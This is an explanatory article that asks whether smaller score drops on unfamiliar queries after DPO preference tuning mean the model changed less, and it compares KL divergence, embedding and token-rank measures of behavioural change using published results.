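# Do smaller performance drops on unfamiliar queries after preference tuning mean that the model changed less?

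## What is being compared when a model's scores fall after preference tuning?

Preference tuning trains a language model on judgements of which of two responses is better. Developers use it late in training, once the model can already write fluent text and follow instructions, to shape tone, format, helpfulness and the readiness to refuse. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced one popular method, direct preference optimisation (DPO). In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) puts DPO slightly behind methods based on reinforcement learning, but notes that developers of leading models still use it widely because it is simple.

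A model can score lower on a test after preference tuning than before, and its scores can fall more on queries that resemble the training data than on queries that don't. A score measures how good the responses are, not how much they changed, so the smaller drop on unfamiliar queries doesn't by itself show that the model changed less on them, though it may have. To infer change from scores, it helps to know what DPO does to a model and which scores to subtract from which.

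### Preference pairs and the reference model

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and it does this again for each later token in the response. The probability of a whole response y, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. When the model answers the same prompt many times, its responses vary according to these probabilities.

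Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, teaches a model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. The resulting model is good at continuing documents but poor at answering people. When Lambert gave the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to a model at this stage, Llama 3.1 405B Base, it named George W. Bush and then went on to text about executive orders, an online-gambling law and a convention on plant varieties.

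Supervised fine-tuning usually comes next. Developers collect prompts paired with good responses and train the model to make those responses more probable. The model learns to answer prompts, but the data contain no examples of responses to avoid.

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which a judge preferred. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) writes it as (x, y_w, y_l), where x is the prompt, y_w is the "chosen" response and y_l is the "rejected" one. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who wants help replying to a professor about a late assignment. The chosen response suggests a polite acknowledgement and drafts an apology with a new deadline. The rejected one advises the student to say they were busy and adds that professors have to deal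 with it.

A preference pair records which response won but not by how much, and it contains no information about other responses the model might have given. The two responses also do not have to come from the model being trained. Lambert reports that most popular datasets for DPO are now synthetic, with a strong model judging the outputs of other models. The recent recipes for the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 take the chosen responses from a large model and the rejected ones from a very small one.

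Before preference tuning begins, developers save a frozen copy of the supervised fine-tuned model, called the reference model, πref. The model in training starts out identical to this copy and then moves away from it. Its distance from πref is how much preference tuning has changed it.

### What DPO aims for

Suppose that someone could attach a number r(x,y), a reward, to every response, with higher numbers for better responses. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a separate reward model to supply such numbers. It then looks for the language model that earns the highest average reward minus a penalty for straying. The penalty is β, a positive number that the developer picks, times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the tuned model's distribution of responses lies from the reference model's. For any given reward this trade-off has an exact best solution:

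π*(y|x) ∝ πref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

A response's probability after tuning is its probability before tuning, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward and then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one (the ∝ sign stands for the rescaling). Suppose a query has only two possible responses, each with probability 50% before tuning, and one earns 0.2 more reward than the other. If β is 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds of the higher-reward response by about 7.4, which raises its probability to 88%. If β is 0.5, the odds are multiplied by only about 1.5, and the probability rises to 60%. A larger β therefore keeps the tuned model closer to the reference model.

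Under the formula, if every response to a query earns the same reward, the ideal model does not change on that query, however high the reward, because only differences in reward matter. A response that the reference model would never give keeps a probability of zero, however good it is. Even with the same β, the ideal model can change by very different amounts on two queries, depending on how much the rewards differ among the responses that the reference model was likely to give.

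DPO pursues the same target without a separate reward model. Solving the formula for the reward gives β·log(π*(y|x)/πref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Nobody can compute that extra term in practice, since it involves a sum over all possible responses, but it is the same for both responses in a pair and vanishes on subtraction. What remains, β times the log of the probability ratio, is the implicit reward. A standard model of choice, the Bradley–Terry model, then takes the probability that y_w beats y_l to be σ(difference in reward), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Making the judges' actual verdicts as probable as possible under that model means minimising the DPO loss, which for one pair is:

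loss = −log σ( β·log[π(y_w|x)/πref(y_w|x)] − β·log[π(y_l|x)/πref(y_l|x)] )

Here π is the model being trained. The term with y_w measures how much more probable the chosen response has become since tuning began, and the term with y_l does the same for the rejected response. The loss is small when the chosen response has gained a lot relative to the rejected one. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss over all the pairs.

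At the start the model and its frozen copy agree, so both ratios are 1, both logs are 0, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69, on every pair. Take β = 0.1 and suppose that training makes the chosen response e times (about 2.7 times) as probable and the rejected one e times less probable. The logs now differ by 2, multiplying by β gives 0.2, and the loss falls to 0.60. For the loss to fall to 0.13, the logs must differ by 20. With β = 0.5, a difference of 4 would be enough, which is another form of the penalty on moving away from the frozen copy. Each pair also influences training less as the margin in favour of its chosen response grows, because its weight in the gradient, which is always between 0 and 1, starts at a half and shrinks towards zero.

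The loss depends only on the difference, though. If training makes the chosen response e times less probable and the rejected one e³ times less probable, the loss is again 0.60. This often happens in real runs. Lambert describes both probabilities falling, with the rejected one falling further. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) shows that driving the rejected response's probability towards zero is enough to minimise the loss, even if the chosen response's probability doesn't rise. Since probabilities add up to one, the probability that the two responses lose goes to responses that no judge compared.

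The same β can therefore let the model move further on some queries than on others. Zeng and colleagues derive the ideal solution by assuming a free choice among all possible policies, that is, all ways of assigning probabilities to responses. But a real network uses one set of weights for every query and learns from a finite set of pairs, and the loss has no term for any query outside that set. Any change in the model's behavior on those other queries is a side effect of tuning.

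### Which kind of unfamiliar

"Out of distribution" covers several situations in this literature, and researchers do not always say which they mean. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) offers a useful way to separate them. It breaks the probability of a preference example into three factors: the probability of the prompt, the probability of the two candidate responses given the prompt, and the probability of the verdict given the prompt and responses. Any of these can differ between training and use.

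The prompts used for tuning and testing can differ in topic or format. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) give examples of both in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, where they tune on engineering questions and test on cookery, or tune on summaries of Reddit posts and test on news articles. The verdicts can also differ, even when the prompt and both responses are the same. A new group of judges may pick the other response, perhaps because they value brevity where the old judges valued thoroughness. Jian and Yang treat changes in prompts and verdicts as shifts that can happen within a single group of users, and add a shift in the mix of groups.

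Comparisons that vary only the queries treat the candidate responses as fixed by a dataset collected in advance. But a familiar query can still be paired with an unfamiliar response, and much of the criticism of DPO concerns this. In a toy experiment with eight prompts and eight responses, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) found that DPO raised the probability from 0.11 to 0.23 for a response absent from the preference data. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) found that unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses both lowered reward models' accuracy, and that unfamiliar responses lowered it more.

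The puzzle of unequal drops concerns unfamiliar queries, meaning a change in x. In-domain queries come from the same kind of source as the preference data, and out-of-domain queries come from a different kind. A query's familiarity doesn't determine whether the model's response is novel, because DPO can push a model towards strange responses to a typical query from its training set and leave the old responses in place for a query unlike any in that set.

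In practice, it is hard to change only the queries. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) move reward models between datasets that share a broad aim, such as helpfulness, and warn that the prompts, response style, annotator instructions and standards for judging responses may all change together. Any of these could explain a different score on the new dataset.

### Four scores, three quantities

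Preference tuning can lower a model's score, mostly because the preferences and the score may not measure the same thing. Lambert describes preference tuning as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. A model's writing can become more pleasant to read while the model gets worse at arithmetic or complies with more harmful requests.

To describe what happened takes four scores: one for each kind of query, before and after. "Before" has to mean the reference model. If the earlier score comes from the pretrained model instead, the comparison mixes in whatever supervised fine-tuning did. With invented numbers, out of 100:

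| | In-domain queries | Out-of-domain queries | In-domain minus out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| After preference tuning | 70 | 55 | 15 |
| Before minus after | 10 | 5 | 5 |

A performance drop is the change in a model's score on one kind of query from before tuning to after, read down a column of the table. It is 10 points on in-domain queries and 5 on out-of-domain queries. A generalisation gap is the difference between a model's scores on the two kinds of query at one time, read along a row. It is 20 points before tuning and 15 after. The 5 in the bottom right corner is both the difference between the two drops and the amount by which the gap shrank. People easily confuse these three quantities, in part because all are measured in points and described using "in-domain" and "out-of-domain".

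Another invented model starts at 72 on familiar queries and 65 on unfamiliar ones, and ends at 70 and 55, like the model in the table. Its final gap is again 15 points, but its scores fell by 2 and 10, so this time the drop is larger on unfamiliar queries. The two models can't be told apart by their final scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* tested its summarisers on news articles after training them on Reddit posts, but published only the scores after tuning, so readers can calculate the gap but not the drops.

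A gap can also exist before preference tuning. Karouzos and colleagues define the gap as the source-domain win rate (how often a judge prefers the model's output to a human-written one) minus the target-domain win rate. On their summarisation task, Llama-3.1-8B won 44.97% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 15.96% on news articles before any fine-tuning. Preference tuning did not cause that 29-point gap, which may reflect how hard the articles were or how good the human summaries were.

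Le and colleagues also report results separately for each set of queries, but they measure gains over a weaker teacher model instead of drops from an earlier copy of the same model. One of their reward models, trained on a harmlessness dataset from Anthropic, beat its teacher by 1.48 points on held-out queries from that dataset and by 0.52 on another harmlessness dataset. Readers could mistake the smaller gain for a smaller change, just as they could with a smaller drop.

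Real drops with the pattern in the table do occur. In one run, Karouzos and colleagues applied DPO to the open model OLMo-3-7B, using synthetic preference pairs on prompts about violence and physical harm. They scored safety as the share of responses that an automatic filter did not flag. On violence prompts, the in-domain ones here, it fell from 95.64% to 63.14%, a drop of 32.5 points. On cybercrime prompts it fell from 99.78% to 74.52%, a drop of 25.3. (They call cybercrime the "source" domain throughout, but in this run the preference data came from the other side.)

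Behavioural change here means how far the distribution of responses to a query moved from the reference model's, for better or worse. The smaller drop in the OLMo run came from a smaller behavioural change only if the model's responses to cybercrime prompts moved less than its responses to violence prompts, and if this is why the safety score fell by seven points less on cybercrime prompts.

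## How can the amount of behavioural change be measured?

To find out whether the OLMo model changed less on cybercrime prompts than on violence prompts, researchers would have to compare it with its reference model on each set of prompts. They can compare the probabilities the two models assign to responses, the responses the models write, or the activity inside the networks. The choice of measure matters because a change that looks large by one measure can look negligible by another.

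### Comparing probabilities

KL divergence is the usual measure. For a query x it is:

KL(tuned‖reference) = Σ π(y|x) · log[ π(y|x) / πref(y|x) ]

The sum runs over every possible response y. For each response, the formula takes the log of how many times more probable tuning made it, then averages these logs over the tuned model's responses. With natural logs, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The result is zero if the two models assign the same probability to every response, and it has no upper limit. Multiplied by β, it is the average implicit reward of the tuned model's responses.

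Swapping the models gives KL(reference‖tuned), which averages over the reference model's responses and usually differs from KL(tuned‖reference). Suppose tuning raises one response from 0.1% to 20% and shrinks all the others in proportion. KL(tuned‖reference) is then 0.88 nats, but KL(reference‖tuned) is only 0.22, because the reference model hardly ever gives the response that changed most. If the response falls from 20% to 0.1% instead, the two values are swapped. KL(tuned‖reference) is therefore more sensitive to responses that were rare and became common, and KL(reference‖tuned) to responses that were common and became rare. Some researchers average the two, as in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026).

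Total variation is simpler. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities for each response. It ranges from 0 to 1 and gives the share of probability that tuning moved from some responses to others. It doesn't depend on ratios, so a response that rises from 0.1% to 1.1% adds as much as one that rises from 50% to 51%. The first rise counts for much more in KL(tuned‖reference).

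Neither measure depends on which response is the most likely one. Here are two invented queries with only two possible responses each:

| Probability of the top response | KL(tuned‖reference) | KL(reference‖tuned) | Total variation | Most likely response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 0.90 to 0.70 | 0.154 | 0.116 | 0.20 | Same as before |
| Falls from 0.52 to 0.48 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.04 | Different |

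For the first query, KL(tuned‖reference) is 0.7·log(0.7/0.9) + 0.3·log(0.3/0.1), or about 0.15 nats. For the second it is 0.48·log(0.48/0.52) + 0.52·log(0.52/0.48), or about 0.003 nats. By this measure, the model's behaviour changed nearly fifty times as much on the first query. But a test that always takes the model's most likely response would show no change on the first query and a completely different answer on the second. Sampling responses at random would give results closer to the KL figures, with about 20 responses in 100 changing on the first query and 4 in 100 on the second.

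KL also doesn't show whether a change was an improvement. In *Displacement Is Not Direction*, Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) compared two language models with 69 compressed copies of them. They counted the questions that only the copy or only the original answered correctly. Among the copies closest to the originals, KL correlated with the number of these questions (0.94 for one model's copies and 0.55 for the other's), but it had no detectable correlation with overall score. Compression isn't preference tuning, but in either case, if 15 out of 100 answers go from wrong to right and 15 go from right to wrong, the score stays the same although 30 answers changed.

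### Estimating KL, and the problem of length

Like the sum in DPO's derivation, the sum in the KL formula has too many terms to compute. The standard workaround is to sample responses from the tuned model and average their log ratios. The estimate is correct on average but noisy. Because some log ratios are negative, a small sample can give a negative estimate, although the true KL is never below zero.

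Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, describe a less noisy way to estimate the KL. At each position in a sampled response, both models assign a probability to every token in the vocabulary, so the KL between the two next-token distributions can be calculated exactly. Adding up these values along the response gives an estimate that is never negative and is no noisier than the simple one. They tested the method on a GPT-2 model they had tuned with DPO to write positive film reviews, using 512 prompts and 4,000 responses to each. The KL was 6.76 per response. With a single response per prompt, the standard deviation of the estimate was 0.11, compared with 0.16 for the simple method.

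A third estimator, common in software for reinforcement learning, adds a correction term that keeps every estimate above zero. In the same test it gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54, and it was especially unstable on neutral and negative prompts. The reference model gave high probability to negative reviews that the tuned model almost never wrote, and when one appeared in the sample, the correction term became enormous. Comparisons between two kinds of query can therefore mislead, because an estimator can be much less reliable on one kind than on the other.

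Length causes a more basic problem, because the KL for a whole response is the expected sum of the KLs at its tokens. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) uses this rule to show how length affects the total. If two models differ by 0.02 nats at every token, the KL is 1 nat for a 50-token response and 6 nats for a 300-token response. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) therefore recommends dividing by the number of tokens when the models share a tokeniser, and by the number of bytes when they don't. A tuned model and its reference model share a tokeniser, so KL per token is enough.

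Dividing by length can hide a change, though. Suppose the reference model opens with a refusal 98% of the time, the tuned model does so 60% of the time, and the two continue identically after any given opening. The first token contributes 0.90 nats to the KL divergence and the rest contribute nothing. The average over a 200-token response is only 0.0045 nats per token, even though more than a third of the responses have gone from refusing to complying.

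### Which tokens carry the change

The refusal example is plausible. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that the KL between safety-trained models and their counterparts without safety training is largely concentrated in the first few tokens. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) looked for the same pattern after DPO. They compared a Llama 3 model trained with DPO to the supervised fine-tuned checkpoint it came from, using 1,000 instructions from two public datasets. They estimated the KL at each position by sampling 1,000 tokens from the DPO model and averaging the log ratios. KL was high for the early tokens and then fell steeply. They published a single curve for all the instructions, so it can't be used to compare familiar queries with unfamiliar ones.

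KL at the hundredth token compares the two models' predictions for that token after the same 99 tokens. Low KL late in such a curve therefore means only that the models would continue a given text in similar ways. DPO may still have changed the later parts of responses, because the reference model might never have generated the tuned model's opening on its own.

The KL doesn't always peak early either. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) describes a method that trains models to reason about safety, and measures KL(tuned‖reference) at each position on two datasets. The KL stayed high through the reasoning and the final answer on safety prompts, but was very low throughout on general prompts. The method isn't DPO, but this is the kind of measurement needed to study the unequal performance drops, because it compares one tuned model with one untuned model and gives a separate curve for each set of queries.

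Researchers can also group tokens by what they express. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to make the open model Gemma 3 12B state fewer falsehoods, then tested whether it had changed more where it used to make errors. Another model, with access to web search, labelled each factual claim in the responses as supported or unsupported. The researchers then computed KL separately for the tokens in each kind of claim, using KL(reference‖tuned) on the reference model's responses and KL(tuned‖reference) on the tuned model's. The model that wrote the text comes first because each direction of KL is an average over the first model's text.

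On the reference model's text, KL averaged 0.0127 per token in supported claims and 0.0166 in unsupported ones, a difference of 31%. On the tuned model's text, it averaged 0.0151 and 0.0187, a difference of 24%, although Prasad and colleagues put the differences at 10–20% in their discussion. By either estimate, they are modest compared with the variation between responses, whose standard deviations ranged from 0.007 to 0.012. The same design would work for comparing in-domain and out-of-domain queries.

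Such comparisons can still pick up differences in wording. A token type may have a high KL merely because it tends to come first in a response. To isolate the effect of the token itself, *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* takes each token type's average KL and subtracts the average KL at the positions where it appears.

### Comparing the responses themselves

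Probabilities aren't always available, since many companies let users see only a model's text. Even when they are, a KL of 6.76 doesn't show what the model now does differently. The easiest alternative to understand is the rate of a named trait, such as the share of responses that are refusals, contain a false claim, use bullet points or trigger a safety filter. The safety score in the OLMo run is one such rate.

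A trait rate measures change only in the trait being counted. In the Gemma experiment, false claims fell by 10%, but the number of claims per response barely changed (63.4 against 63.6) and a judge model preferred the tuned model's responses only 50.9% of the time. Measuring only the number of claims or the judge's preferences would have shown almost no change. A rate can also stay level when some responses gain the trait and others lose it, just as the compressed models' scores stayed level while individual responses changed.

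Embeddings make it possible to measure change without naming a trait. An embedding model turns each response into a list of numbers, which is a point in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. The simplest measure is the distance between the tuned model's average point and the reference model's. This measure misses changes that leave the average where it was. For example, if the reference model answers a query with warm praise half the time and harsh criticism the other half, and these lie at +1 and −1 on a line, its average is 0. If the tuned model always gives a lukewarm answer at 0, the distance between the averages is zero, although no response is the same as before.

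Energy distance fixes this by also using the spread within each group. It equals 2C − V₁ − V₂, where C is the average distance between a response from one group and a response from the other, and V₁ and V₂ are the average distances between responses within each group. In the example, C is 1, V₁ is 1 and V₂ is 0, so the energy distance is 1. It is zero only if the two distributions of points are the same.

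Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, used energy distance to test whether DPO makes models write less like people. They tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on answers from Reddit or StackExchange that people had written and voted on. They then sampled responses to held-out questions and measured their distance from the human answers before and after DPO. When they fine-tuned the models on the human answers before DPO, DPO moved the responses further from the human ones in all four combinations of model and dataset, by 0.033 to 0.097. When they skipped that step, DPO moved the responses closer in three of the four, by 0.028 to 0.047.

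These figures measure how much the model's distance from human writing changed, not how far the model moved from the reference model. A model could change a great deal and still end up as far from human writing as it began. To measure behavioural change with the same formula, researchers would replace the human responses with the reference model's responses.

All embedding measures also depend on the embedding model. Two answers to an arithmetic question that differ in one digit may have nearly identical embeddings, while a change of format alone may make the embeddings of two equivalent answers differ.

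### Looking inside the network

When a network processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can run the same text through the tuned model and the reference model and measure how far apart the activations are at a given layer. Because the tuned model started as a copy of the reference model, they can compare the activations neuron by neuron.

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a popular measure for networks without a common starting point, and *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) explains it clearly. For each network, it tabulates how similar the activations are for every pair of inputs in a set. CKA is the similarity between the two networks' tables, so it compares how the networks organise the inputs, regardless of which neurons represent them.

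Activation measures reflect behaviour less directly than the others. Activations may change without affecting the output, and a small change in them may be enough to change the model's answer. The measures also conflict. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) reports that CKA and another method give different results for which layers of two networks are most similar. It also describes a set of test cases where no measure predicted differences in performance better than chance.

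In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small image classifier on a new task and tested which measure of change on that task best predicted how much the classifier forgot of an old one. KL(reference‖tuned) accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, KL(tuned‖reference) for 93% and total variation for 80%. Distances between activations accounted for 52–55%, and distances between weights for 34–58%.

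That result is a good reason to prefer KL to weights or activations, but it concerns predicting lost performance in a tiny network. In the same paper's language-model experiments, KL(reference‖tuned) accounted for 71% of the variation in lost performance. *Retaining by Doing* (2025), which estimated KL from 100 examples, found a correlation of only 0.52 with performance drops on other tasks. How tightly KL limits a change in scores is a separate mathematical question.

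### Making figures for two sets of queries comparable

If the KL is 4 nats per response on in-domain queries and 2 on out-of-domain queries, but the in-domain responses are twice as long, the change per token is the same. The total KL measures how far the distribution over whole responses moved, while the average per token better reflects how strongly tuning affected each step. Reporting both, along with KL over the first few dozen tokens, prevents most misreadings caused by differences in length.

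KL(tuned‖reference) also depends on the reference model's entropy, which measures how spread out its responses are. Entropy is zero if the model always gives the same response and grows as more responses become likely. In the earlier example, where tuning multiplied the odds of the better response by 7.4, the reference model was split 50–50, so its entropy was 0.69 nats and KL was 0.33. With the same reward difference and β, a reference model that already gave the better response 99% of the time would have an entropy of 0.06 nats, and KL would be only 0.006.

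The model's behaviour changed less in the second case, so it would be wrong to "correct" the KL by dividing it by entropy. But the smaller figure doesn't mean that training pushed less hard on that query. To study how hard training pushed, a researcher can compare familiar and unfamiliar queries on which the reference model had similar entropy. Another option is regression. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) uses it to analyse how varied models' responses are, with a separate baseline for each combination of model and task and further terms for response length.

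KL values are also easier to interpret alongside typical values for other pairs of models. In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) estimated KL between many pairs of models on 10,000 fixed passages of text. Models that differed only in the random seed used for pretraining were about 0.1 bits per byte apart. The median was 0.40 between a model and its fine-tuned version and 2.2 between randomly chosen models of any type. These figures can't be compared with a KL per response, which is measured on text the models wrote themselves. They also depend on the passages, and Kishino and colleagues did not test how they would change with text from another domain.

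Finally, measures based on sampled responses need a noise floor, which is the value the measure gives when nothing has changed. To find it, researchers sample the reference model twice on the same queries and compare the two batches as if one came from the tuned model. They need to do this separately for each set of queries, because the model's responses can vary more on one set than on another. Suppose two batches from the reference model are on average 0.30 apart on in-domain queries and 0.45 apart on out-of-domain ones, while the average distance between a tuned response and a reference response is 0.40 in-domain and 0.48 out-of-domain. Subtracting the noise floor leaves 0.10 in-domain and 0.03 out-of-domain, which reverses the order of the raw distances.

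Trait rates also have a noise floor. If half of a model's responses have some trait, the rates in two batches of 200 will differ by more than 5 points about a third of the time by chance alone. If 95% have it, they will differ by more than about 2 points equally often. KL has no such floor, because the log ratio between a model and itself is zero for every response. To see the noise in a KL estimate, a researcher has to repeat the estimate for the tuned model.

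Yuan and colleagues estimated how much their measure varies by chance. They split each model's responses at random into halves and found differences in energy distance between −0.009 and +0.015. Most of the changes that they attribute to DPO are well outside that range, but one is close to the edge of it. For Qwen on the Reddit questions, without the fine-tuning on human answers, DPO moved responses away from the human ones by 0.016.

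## Do models change less on out-of-domain queries after DPO?

In one published experiment, a DPO-tuned model differed from its reference model much less on out-of-domain queries than on in-domain ones. The experiment covered only one model and one out-of-domain test set, and the model's score on that set rose. Other studies report scores or trait rates for both kinds of query but don't measure the overall change. These scores and rates moved more in-domain in some studies and more out-of-domain in others, sometimes by a wide margin.

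The only direct evidence of whether DPO changes a model less on out-of-domain queries is a comparison of the tuned model's behaviour with the reference model's on both in-domain and out-of-domain queries. Scores and trait rates are indirect. A large change in a score means the responses changed at least enough to produce it, but responses can also change a lot while the score barely moves, because gains and losses can cancel out.

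### Counting shifted tokens

The direct evidence comes from *Beyond Under-Alignment*, in which Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to make models state fewer falsehoods. They sampled several biographies of each of a set of famous people from LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. A tool called FActScore split each biography into individual facts and calculated the percentage that a knowledge source supported. The chosen biography in each preference pair had the higher percentage. This gave 2,730 pairs for LLaMA-2 and 2,777 for LLaMA-3. They then trained each model on its own pairs, once with DPO and once with each of four related methods.

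The in-domain test was 44 more biographies. There were three out-of-domain tests:

- FAVA, 100 open-ended requests for information, such as one to explain Hypermarcas, including its industry and a key person
- FPQA, 986 questions that rest on a false premise
- KUQA, 946 questions with short answers, such as which languages Mila Kunis spoke as a child

To measure behavioural change, the researchers had the tuned LLaMA-2 write a response and then fed the same text to the reference model. At each position, both models rank every possible next token by probability. The researchers compared the two models' ranks for the token that the tuned model had written, and called it a shifted token if the ranks differed. Suppose the tuned model writes "Duvall is an American actor", and ranks "actor" first after "Duvall is an American". If the reference model ranks "film" first and "actor" second there,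 "actor" is a shifted token with a rank difference of 1.

Shifted tokens were almost three times as frequent in the biographies as in the FAVA responses. (The researchers write in their introduction that the FAVA figure was less than a third of the biography figure, which slightly overstates the difference reported in their results section.) They concluded that the model's behaviour changed far less on out-of-domain queries.

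Length is unlikely to explain a difference of that size. After DPO, LLaMA-2's biographies contained about 33.5 facts each, right or wrong, and its FAVA responses about 30.7. A model compared with itself has no shifted tokens, so there is also no baseline noise to subtract.

Unlike KL, the count misses even large changes in probability that leave the ranking as it was. It also registers tiny changes that reorder two nearly tied tokens. Some of the threefold difference could therefore reflect how often the reference model was nearly undecided between two tokens. But this would probably have raised the count on FAVA, because LLaMA-2 got far more facts wrong there than in biographies and so was presumably less sure of what to write. Yet fewer of its tokens changed rank on FAVA.

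The result looks sound for this pair of test sets. FAVA is the closest of the three unfamiliar sets to the training data, since both call for paragraphs of facts. If models changed less as queries became less familiar, they should change even less on the other two sets than on FAVA.

### The test sets where scores fell

The scores on those other sets suggest otherwise. The figures below are percentages of supported facts for the first two sets and percentages of correct answers for the last two, before and after DPO:

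| Test set | LLaMA-2 | Change | LLaMA-3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (in-domain) | 82.11 → 87.35 | +5.24 | 86.37 → 91.94 | +5.57 |
| FAVA | 60.37 → 62.37 | +2.00 | 69.14 → 72.32 | +3.18 |
| FPQA | 22.99 → 36.18 | +13.19 | 82.91 → 56.01 | −26.90 |
| KUQA | 68.09 → 65.11 | −2.98 | 74.29 → 70.21 | −4.08 |

Yuan, Chen and colleagues considered two possible explanations for poor results on unfamiliar queries. In "under-alignment", tuning is so superficial that the model behaves much as before on such queries. In "over-alignment", the model learns an irrelevant feature of the training data, such as a vague and flattering tone, and applies it where it does harm. They took the token count as evidence for under-alignment.

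But the count includes FAVA, where the score rose, so there is no drop to explain. Scores dropped on KUQA for both models and on FPQA for LLaMA-3. LLaMA-3's accuracy on FPQA fell by 26.9 points, so DPO turned a right answer into a wrong one on at least a quarter of the questions. LLaMA-2's accuracy on the same questions rose by 13.2 points. Biographies are scored by the percentage of supported facts, which isn't comparable to the percentage of correct answers on FPQA, so these figures can't show that either model changed more on FPQA than on biographies. They do show that training on biographies changed many of the answers to FPQA questions.

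The paper's introduction gives 8.47% as the largest drop, which makes the change look smaller than it was. That number matches the drop in LLaMA-3's average score across all four test sets, including biographies, after training with RSO, a DPO variant. On FPQA alone, LLaMA-3's score fell by more than 35 points after RSO.

Two of the other methods also lowered LLaMA-3's biography score much less than its accuracy on FPQA or KUQA. KTO, which learns from single responses marked as good or bad, lowered the biography score only from 86.37 to 86.17 but lowered FPQA accuracy by 17 points. IPO, which is meant to reduce overfitting to the preference data, lowered the biography score by 3.6 points and KUQA accuracy by 18.1 points.

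Another experiment varied the number of biography pairs used to train LLaMA-2. As the number grew, scores on biographies and FAVA soon levelled off, but accuracy on KUQA kept falling sharply. The extra pairs must therefore have had more than a slight effect on the model's short answers.

Having concluded that the problem was under-alignment, the researchers tried to make the training signal more specific. They repeatedly asked the model whether individual facts from the biographies were true, and turned inconsistent answers into preference pairs. LLaMA-3 scored 56.01% on FPQA and 70.21% on KUQA after DPO training on biographies alone. Adding 2,063 of the new pairs raised its accuracy to 67.30% and 77.27%, but slightly lowered its scores on biographies and FAVA. Pairs built from random trivia questions about the same celebrities did just as well on KUQA (77.90%) but reduced FPQA accuracy to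 50.21%. So more training on short factual questions helped with short factual questions, but LLaMA-3 remained well below its original 82.91% on FPQA.

### Recomputing changes in win rate

Karouzos and colleagues' study of domain shift includes many more before-and-after comparisons, all of them indirect. They paired Reddit posts with news articles for summarisation, questions from Reddit's AskEngineers forum with questions from AskCulinary for helpfulness, and cybercrime prompts with violence prompts for the safety test described earlier. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B with five methods. DPO, KTO and ORPO learn from a fixed dataset, while PPO and GRPO are reinforcement-learning methods in which the model writes new responses during training and a reward model scores them.

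For summaries and answers, the score is the win rate against human-written responses, as judged by GPT-5-nano. The DPO runs on these two tasks used a β of 0.1 and one pass through the data, which was about 92,000 preference pairs for Reddit summaries.

In the study's best-known DPO result, Llama has a win rate of 89.87% on Reddit posts and 58.09% on news articles. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this 31.78-point gap to overfitting, but most of it existed before DPO. The untuned model had a gap of 29.01 points, and supervised fine-tuning on Reddit posts reduced it to 23.50, with win rates of 59.57% on Reddit posts and 36.07% on news. DPO then raised the win rate by 30.30 points on Reddit posts and 22.02 on news, which widened the gap by about 8 points.

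As before, the changes below are the DPO model's score minus the starting checkpoint's score, in points. In every row, the preference pairs came from Reddit posts or engineering questions. The rows differ in the data used for supervised fine-tuning.

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning data | Reddit posts (in-domain) | News articles (out-of-domain) | Engineering (in-domain) | Cookery (out-of-domain) |
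|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | In-domain | +30.30 | +22.02 | −0.01 | +1.37 |
| Llama | Both | +26.16 | +11.19 | +0.26 | −1.88 |
| Llama | Out-of-domain | +1.63 | +1.92 | −4.52 | −0.25 |
| OLMo | In-domain | −2.35 | +2.66 | −1.05 | −6.82 |
| OLMo | Both | +46.28 | +26.50 | −3.26 | −8.76 |
| OLMo | Out-of-domain | +51.42 | +22.16 | −1.51 | −8.53 |

The rows marked "In-domain" are less certain than the others because Karouzos and colleagues also applied DPO directly to the untuned models, and their discussion seems to mix the two set-ups. The gaps they quote for KTO and ORPO appear to come from different ones. If the 89.87% belongs to the run that started from the untuned Llama, DPO's gains in that run were nearly equal, at 44.90 points on Reddit posts and 42.13 on news. The run that followed supervised fine-tuning would then have gained 25.60 points on Reddit posts and only 2.22 on news.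 Either way, the gain is larger in-domain, but the size of the difference depends heavily on which run the 89.87% belongs to.

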